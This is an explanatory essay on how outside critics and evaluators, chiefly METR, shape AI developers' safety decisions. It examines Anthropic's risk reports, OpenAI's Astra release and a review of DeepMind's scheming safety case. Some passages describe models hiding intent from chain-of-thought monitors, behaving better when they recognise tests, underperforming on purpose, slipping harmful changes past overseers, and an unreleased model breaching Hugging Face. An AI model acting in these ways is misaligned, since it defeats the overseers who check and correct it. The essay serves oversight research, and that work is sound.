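# How outside expert criticism can change AI developers' safety decisions

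## What developers decide and publish, and who can object

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public or other businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Before one of these companies releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-protected computers or greatly speed up AI research itself. The company then makes a safety decision on its own authority, judging whether the risk is acceptable and acting on that judgement.

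Since 2023, developers have also published the rules they intend to follow and much of their test data, so outside experts can challenge both. A biologist might object that a test proves little, or a policy researcher that a promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer has kept it.

### The decisions and who takes them

Most safety decisions start from a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer's own policy requires further measures, such as stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement.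 The first biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is close to OpenAI's High, and covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

Neither definition includes a number, so the company has to set one. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below those levels, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. It may also ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or an outside assessment. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and tools may reveal more capabilities later. A finding of "below the threshold" therefore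 depends on how good the tests were, which is a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Next the company has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI requires this decision before release for a model rated High, and as early as development for a model rated Critical. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur and match each with a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or restricting who gets access. They also estimate how well each safeguard works. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.

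Developers also decide whether to release a model to the public and whether to use it within the company. Internal use matters because a capable model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

OpenAI made all of these decisions about one model, Astra, within a month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity and would slow development. OpenAI already had reason to doubt its own judgement, because another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging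 Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the company's new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest of them on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September.

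Very few people have the final word on safety decisions, so an outside critic who wants a different decision has to persuade one or two executives, or else a board. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides and can do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members. The board of directors can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must both approve only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already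 create.

### The documents that open a decision to criticism

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic published the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and OpenAI's is called the *Preparedness Framework*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Legislators in California and the European Union have since built on these policies, and OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate document to show how its practices fit the legal requirements.

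Frameworks change often. Anthropic's framework reached its ninth version in July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own. A critic has to check which version was in force when the company made the decision being criticized.

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on misuse, attempts to trick the model and how reliably it stays within its instructions, and describes how OpenAI secured the model for internal use. It also has a dated list of changes. OpenAI added a caution to the section on the model's behaviour that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later, three weeks after release, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the tests wrongly.

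A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some it uses only internally. The report is much like a system card, but Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks and account for any changes to its safeguards since the previous report. Anthropic may remove passages from the public version, but it promises to disclose each time that it has done so.

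A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the company's controls would prevent harm even if the model had it, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A safety case is probably the most useful of these documents to a critic, because each step can be challenged separately. A table of scores alone doesn't show how the company got from the scores to its decision.

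### The critics and what they have to work with

Scholars at universities and institutes such as GovAI mostly work from published text and models that anyone can use, which can be enough to find a defect. After Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, readers pointed out that one threshold was ambiguous. It could have meant AI doubling the pace of AI progress or AI doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress, and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

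Civil-society groups campaign, publish ratings and brief legislators, and they too depend largely on what companies choose to publish. In a study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, Stelling and her colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final decision. Outsiders cannot easily show that a company has broken such a promise. Stelling and her colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure only what companies have written down, and that a company may do more or less than that in practice.

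Auditors and evaluators have technical staff who test models or check a developer's claims. They include METR, a non-profit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They sometimes see material that the public does not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that they need this access because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Most outside assessment still relies on public information. When developers do share more, they usually do so under private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Access does seem to help. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the UK institute and its US counterpart, which found safety problems that developers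 then fixed.

The boundaries between these groups are loose. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself has authors from universities, from SaferAI and from METR.

### Four kinds of scrutiny

People use "review", "audit" and "assessment" almost interchangeably, and companies benefit from the confusion because "independently audited" sounds better than "shown to outside experts". To tell what a company means, it helps to ask whether the experts apply a standard, whether they have access to what they are evaluating, and whether anyone has a duty to report the findings.

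External review is an outside party's written judgement on a developer's safety argument, given by a reviewer who has taken on a duty to report. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Criticism requires no duty to report, stated standard or inside access, so anyone who can read a public document and make an argument about it can offer it.

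| Kind of scrutiny | Stated standard? | Non-public access? | Duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | No | No | No |
| External review | Not required | Often, to an unredacted argument | **Yes, a written judgement** |
| Audit | **Yes** | Usually | Yes, on whether the developer met the standard |
| Embedded assessment | Not required | **Yes, close to an employee's** | Depends on the agreement |

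Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In the first, Anthropic sends its risk report, with almost nothing removed, to an outside organisation and asks for public comments within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic has to arrange this review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. In the second, a third party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, a review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

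### Three questions, and an invented case

Any channel through which criticism reaches a developer can be assessed by whether the developer must show its evidence, respond to the criticism, and change its decision. Obligation matters because developers often do all three voluntarily and can stop when it becomes inconvenient. A developer is answerable if it must respond with reasons but need not comply. Criticism is binding only if the developer has a legal or constitutional obligation to act on it.

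A hypothetical developer's framework puts a model over the biological-risk threshold if it gives novices substantial extra help. To test this, the company asks 40 people without laboratory training to plan a routine procedure with a harmless bacterium. Half may use only the internet, and half may also use the model. The company decides beforehand that a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' success rates would be a warning sign. Without the model, 17 out of 20 people produce a workable plan, and with it 18 do. The gap is 5 points, so the company declares the model below the threshold and releases it.

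An outside biologist objects that the task was too easy. Since 85 per cent of people managed it without the model, the gap could not have exceeded 15 points, and no model could have reached the warning mark. The company's result would have been "below the threshold" even if the model were dangerous, so it does not support the decision. She has not shown that the model is dangerous, and a harder task might also have produced a small gap.

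Real tests can understate a model's ability for other reasons. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having the model reason step by step, though the company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

The biologist needs the right evidence to make her objection. If the system card gives only the 5-point gap and the 20-point mark, she may suspect a problem, but she cannot prove it without the score of the group that didn't use the model. An external reviewer with the full report would probably have that figure, and an embedded assessor might also discover that an employee had raised the same point months earlier. An auditor could have the figure and still pass the company if the standard is the company's own framework, because staff set the mark in advance, ran the test and obtained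 the right signatures. OpenAI commits in its framework to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise where it thinks this necessary.

If she does get the figure and publishes her objection, the company might reply that the test was one of several, which would at least let others examine the rest, or it might say nothing. Under its rules for external review, Anthropic asks the reviewer to explain any disagreement publicly but does not have to publish a reply.

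The company could repeat the test with a harder task, add safeguards in the meantime or leave everything as it is. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may seek an independent expert's opinion and consider it alongside other evidence. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives outside experts the power to reverse a decision. If the executives disagree with the biologist's objection, the model stays on sale unless their board intervenes or the law requires them to withdraw it.

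## When a criticism can be said to have changed a decision

Developers often change something after outsiders criticise a safety decision. A company may correct a figure, rewrite an argument, or announce months later that it has crossed a threshold after all. Critics like to take credit for these changes, and the company has a reason to give it to them, because listening to experts looks responsible. So neither side's word is enough to establish that the criticism caused the change.

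A revision is a change in a safety decision, or in its stated grounds, that would not have happened when it did without the criticism. The definition includes timing because timing can matter as much as the change itself. If a critic's objection leads a company to replace a bad test in January instead of June, that counts as a revision, because people would otherwise have relied on the test for another five months.

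### Five grades of revision

Some revisions matter far more than others to the people exposed to the risk. When the hypothetical biologist objected that a test was too easy, the company could have responded in any of five ways.

| Grade | What the developer changes | What the company might do for the biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected fact | A statement about the evidence | Publish the missing score of the group that worked without the model |
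| Repaired reasoning | The argument from the evidence to the decision | Drop the easy test from its case, or repeat it with a harder task |
| Changed verdict | The judgement itself | Announce that it can no longer rule out that the model is over the threshold |
| Changed safeguard or action | What it does about the model | Restrict who can use the model, or withdraw it |
| Changed rule | The framework for later decisions | Require future tests to be hard enough to reveal a large gap |

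These kinds of change can occur separately. A company can add a safeguard while insisting that its original verdict was right, and it can rewrite a rule without affecting any model. For example, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026 after readers had complained, but by its own account the substance of the rule stayed much the same. It is more useful to compare changes by how much they disrupt the developer's business. Correcting a sentence delays nothing, while withdrawing a model can mean weeks of lost sales, so a developer that readily makes corrections may still refuse to do anything more.

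### Ruling out other causes

Nobody can observe what a company would have decided without the criticism, so the evidence that it caused a change is always indirect. The criticism must have reached the company before the change, and the change should address the critic's specific point. Dated drafts from before and after the criticism are stronger evidence.

A change that closely matches a criticism may still have had another cause. The company may have obtained new evidence in the meantime, such as results from a stronger model, or planned the change long before the criticism appeared. If it was about to sell shares to the public, its lawyers may have insisted on a candid statement to meet disclosure requirements. Its own staff may also have raised the same objection.

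Critics can also get too little credit. A company that knows outsiders will read its report may write it more carefully and leave out some claims. Nobody will see those omitted claims, so documented revisions probably understate critics' influence.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are unusually well suited to this kind of test. METR reviewed the company's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and in the earlier reviews it recorded which of its objections Anthropic had addressed and when.

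### The drafts of October 2025 and March 2026

METR's first review concerned sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own would help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR a draft of its argument in August 2025, and the two organisations spent about two months exchanging questions, answers and new versions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how one of METR's questions uncovered a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this working for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway, and monitoring then gives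 less protection. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's follow-up question led Anthropic to correct a fact, and the evidence for that causal link is about as strong as such evidence gets. Anthropic had already given its answer when the question prompted the inquiry, and the correction concerned exactly what METR had asked about. Anthropic might have found the error later, but it had already drafted the report without noticing the mistake.

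METR's objections also fell from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier version of its review to 9 minor and 3 significant in the published version. These totals are only a rough guide to its influence, because some of the final objections were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised outside the written review. METR agreed with the verdict that the risk was low. It had also urged Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on the reasoning of future models, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps in that direction. METR may have helped to change an action, but only if Anthropic took those steps.

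The next review, in March 2026, examined a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the same way. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sent a draft on 11 February, METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then reviewed the report a second time and published both reviews so that readers could compare them.

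This comes close to a controlled comparison, since the same reviewers judged the same report twice within a month. The reviewers dropped two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic revised the report. One significant objection was that Anthropic's main argument dealt mostly with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, although a model could also pick up dangerous goals at other stages. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear enough what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, and METR wanted claims that a test could prove wrong.

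Anthropic's internal stress-testing team had also written a draft review of the report, which may have prompted some of the improvements. But METR states that Anthropic made the revisions in response to METR's questions and first review, and it lists each removed objection. Anthropic also persuaded METR on some points. For example, METR dropped a complaint about the model's improved willingness to help with safety research after Anthropic privately explained what had caused the improvement. A count of removed objections should exclude such cases, because the critic changed position.

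The March episode therefore counts as repaired reasoning, and the case that criticism caused the repair is again strong. Anthropic's verdict that the risk was "very low but not negligible" stayed the same, and METR agreed with it both times. METR's two main complaints also remained. It thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 per cent. Adopting this would have counted as a changed safeguard, but it was still only a recommendation when METR finished its second review.

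### The staff survey of May 2026

In the section on automated research and development in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May 2026, METR accepted this conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it.

Anthropic could no longer learn much from most of its tests of how well its models work on their own, because the models had reached the top of the scale. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was that this was unlikely, with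 a chance below 50 per cent.

Five of the 16 people gave a higher answer. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

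During the review Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered no. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not answered. One answer hardly changes the totals, but Anthropic had reported the result as unanimous. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue.

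The survey's design was a bigger problem. If all 16 people had put the chance that the model met the threshold at 45 per cent, each would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought it did. METR also found that the wording encouraged reassuring answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could have had the same effect, although METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

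METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, but models could speed up that research enormously without doing all of it. They might, for example, write all the code and run and analyse every experiment while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR accepted the conclusion because it had evidence beyond Anthropic's original report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's report alone.

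METR gave Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April. The first dealt with the report as it stood, and the second assumed two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would explain that one person had never directly answered, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question. The result was a corrected fact, or at least an agreed correction. There is a good case that the review caused this, because no outsider could have discovered that the answer was missing without METR's access to Anthropic's staff. The complaints about the survey's design remained, because Anthropic had already held the survey and could not fix them by editing the report.

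None of these three reviews shows whether METR could have changed a verdict, because METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict each time. The unchanged verdicts are therefore not evidence that METR lacked influence. Anthropic was willing to fix its arguments, but it might still have rejected an unwelcome conclusion.

### The August report and the October review

Anthropic changed a verdict in its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

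New evidence is a simpler explanation for this than a delayed response to METR. In March, METR complained that Anthropic's evidence about misalignment was weaker than the company claimed, but agreed that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic had different models to assess, including one that it used internally and did not plan to release.

METR reviewed this part of the report only after Anthropic had published its own judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, more than two months later. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. The only changes they record are small adjustments to their own text after feedback from Anthropic, which left their conclusions the same. There is no sign that Anthropic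 changed anything in response, so on present evidence the review reached none of the five grades.

### The acceleration threshold

On automated research, METR and Anthropic came much closer to actually disagreeing about the verdict. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, because a company whose models improve ever faster may lose the ability to check them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before.

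Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the fastest long stretch it has seen without much help from AI, and with what it would expect today without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes such a doubling or expects one.

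Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly calculates how much higher this bar is than a doubling of researchers' output. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra thinks the true figure may by now be about ten, because the easier discoveries are made first. These numbers depend on a very simple model, but they show why the April clarification of the threshold was useful.

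Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers took this at face value. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

Anthropic had been less certain in the private version, which METR was able to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to give early warning, implied an acceleration of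 1.97.

At that rate, twelve months of work bring as much progress as 23.6 months did before, which is about eleven days short of the 24-month threshold. Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but no measurement of this kind is accurate to within eleven days in two years. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR made this criticism in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the last day the risk report covered, posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though Zinner notes that METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

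### METR's own measurement

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR placed a small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

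METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

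In one check, METR included models from all developers, and the estimate fell noticeably, to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, while other factors had probably helped at the start in late 2025. If that is right, the policy's condition about automation is easily satisfied. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

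Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable conclusion from the headline figure, but the range of estimates is also consistent with the opposite one, so Anthropic could have decided either way based on the numbers.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

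Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks, and it described its position on the threshold in documents for investors. Zinner compared three versions. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, dated 2 November in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company admitted that this had happened to it before and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

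METR published on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic filed a third version, in which it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The dates make it plausible that METR influenced Anthropic's changed verdict, and so do METR's access and public criticism. METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company asking about this question, and on 5 November it gave the public a reason to doubt what Anthropic had written in August. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that day, so investors could read it too. If Anthropic had kept telling them that the threshold was merely close, it would have been repeating a claim that an independent evaluator with access to its data had already publicly questioned.

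Anthropic's stated reason, however, is evidence against METR's influence. It based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism was about acceleration that had already taken place. Anthropic could have conceded that point and declared that the observed pace had doubled, but it did not. Nor did it identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. A company might give the same reason if it wanted to act on a criticism without admitting that its August statement had been misleading, so METR could still have influenced the decision, though Anthropic never acknowledged this.

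Anthropic wrote "may imminently meet" in its filing of 2 November, three days before METR published, so the publication cannot have caused that first change, but an unpublished draft might have. Anthropic must have had a draft before 5 November, because it made redactions to it, but it is unclear whether it had the draft by 2 November. METR's staff had finished their work at the company four days before the filing, and for the spring reviews METR had sent Anthropic drafts one to two weeks before the final versions. Even without a draft, Anthropic's executives could have learned from METR's interviews and questions what the assessment was likely to conclude.

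Each of the rival explanations remains possible in this case. Anthropic had new evidence, since nearly four months passed between 15 July and the determination. That evidence was probably not a single new model, because Anthropic wrote in the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company was also planning to publish more about acceleration anyway, according to the same document.

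The share sale may be the best explanation of the timing. A company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to update its position before investors bought shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page for its safety policy. If Anthropic had reached the determination mainly through its safety process, one might expect it to have appeared in one of those places first.

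Legal caution and outside criticism may also have worked together. Lawyers worry about statements that someone can contradict, and METR had just become able to do that. If so, METR did affect the decision, but only because a share sale happened to be under way.

METR probably influenced when Anthropic announced its verdict and how plainly it did so. There isn't enough evidence to say that Anthropic would have reached a different verdict in November without METR, and the case for influence is much weaker here than for the corrected statement about training in 2025. A dated draft, or an explanation from Anthropic of what changed between 2 and 10 November, could settle the question.

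### What followed from the new verdict

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. As Zinner describes the policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of whether its models pursue the aims it intended. It wants its staff and tools to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do so through bug-bounty programmes. Future risk reports should describe progress on these plans, with external review.

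The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had already concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

One of the planned measures was in place a month before the determination. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that in February 2026 the company set a goal, for its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, of outdoing its bug-bounty participants by 1 January 2027. It met the goal on 6 October with an automated system. A reader who looked only at the policy and the November filing could easily mistake this planned change for a consequence of the determination.

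In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. As of early December, there is no public evidence that it has added a safeguard or slowed any work because of the determination. The verdict has therefore changed, but no resulting change in action is known. One could still follow, since the company has had less than four weeks to act.

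Anthropic did publish new information relevant to the same risk on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Developers rarely share this figure, and sharing it could help several of them agree on common limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan presented the release as a response to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's equivalent figures a month earlier.

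## What a critic may see and publish

METR could challenge the wording of Anthropic's August report because it had read the private version. Critics who have only the published text can show that a developer's argument is weak, but they usually can't tell whether the developer left out better evidence. Critics with more access can often find out, though the developer then gets a say in what they publish.

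### A review from published text

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model could do severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people monitor it. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both abilities. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks one is enough.

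Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument with very little help from DeepMind. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, around four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, because developers who check their own arguments tend to look for confirmation. They went through the safety case step by step and listed its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a particular step. Two reviewers each took half of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument, with its own evidence, that the safety case does not justify using the system. The reviewers used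 a demanding standard from safety engineering, under which a case succeeds only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. It had written elsewhere that society, not DeepMind, should decide whether a given harm is severe. Nobody can check whether a model is incapable of severe harm without a definition, so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

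The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of their criticism is too harsh, but readers of the published text cannot tell which it was. DeepMind did not explain what it meant by "internal deployment" either. A model that a few research teams use is much less worrying than one available throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Gmail.

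The reviewers' most interesting objection is to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code placed over four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases ordinary checks failed to catch a single bad change, so nobody had to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion mark, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its argument is about deliberate sabotage. But a scheming model could submit the same kind of faulty change, and would need to get it past its overseers only once.

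DeepMind's test results supported a narrower claim than the one it made. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without expert stealth would fail DeepMind's tasks almost every time, but a model with it would fail half the time, because the tasks were unrealistic or the model underperformed on purpose. A failure would then be only about twice as likely from the incapable model, so it would be weak evidence that a model lacked expert stealth. The reviewers gave no such numbers because they considered them too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

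The counter-cases covered this weakness and two others. DeepMind relied on human oversight, but an AI system can produce more work than people can review, and tired overseers start to ignore alerts. DeepMind had also tested only the model, whereas companies in aviation and nuclear power must show that their organisation and working methods are safe as well.

The reviewers found no full description of the system and its tools, no systematic analysis of how it could cause harm, and no account of who would supervise it. They acknowledged that DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them. They spent part of their time building substitutes for the missing documents, and wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the material. Their review established that the published argument was too weak for a high-stakes decision, but not that Gemini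 was dangerous or that DeepMind had decided without better evidence.

The reviewers mention no reply from DeepMind to these objections and no change to the safety case. Their paper came too late to affect the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind published its model card, a short description of the model and its tests, in June 2025, and the reviewers finished their paper in April 2026.

Six people who spend one day a week for 13 weeks on a review like this could do the same work in 13 days if they worked full-time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing its concerns about the model. METR took two weeks to produce its first draft review of the Opus 4.6 report, with answers from Anthropic's staff. A full-time team could probably finish a first round of criticism before a release if it received the documents early enough. It is much less certain that a developer would leave time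 to answer the criticism and let the reviewers check the answer. Barrett and colleagues completed only one round and leave open how many a good review needs.

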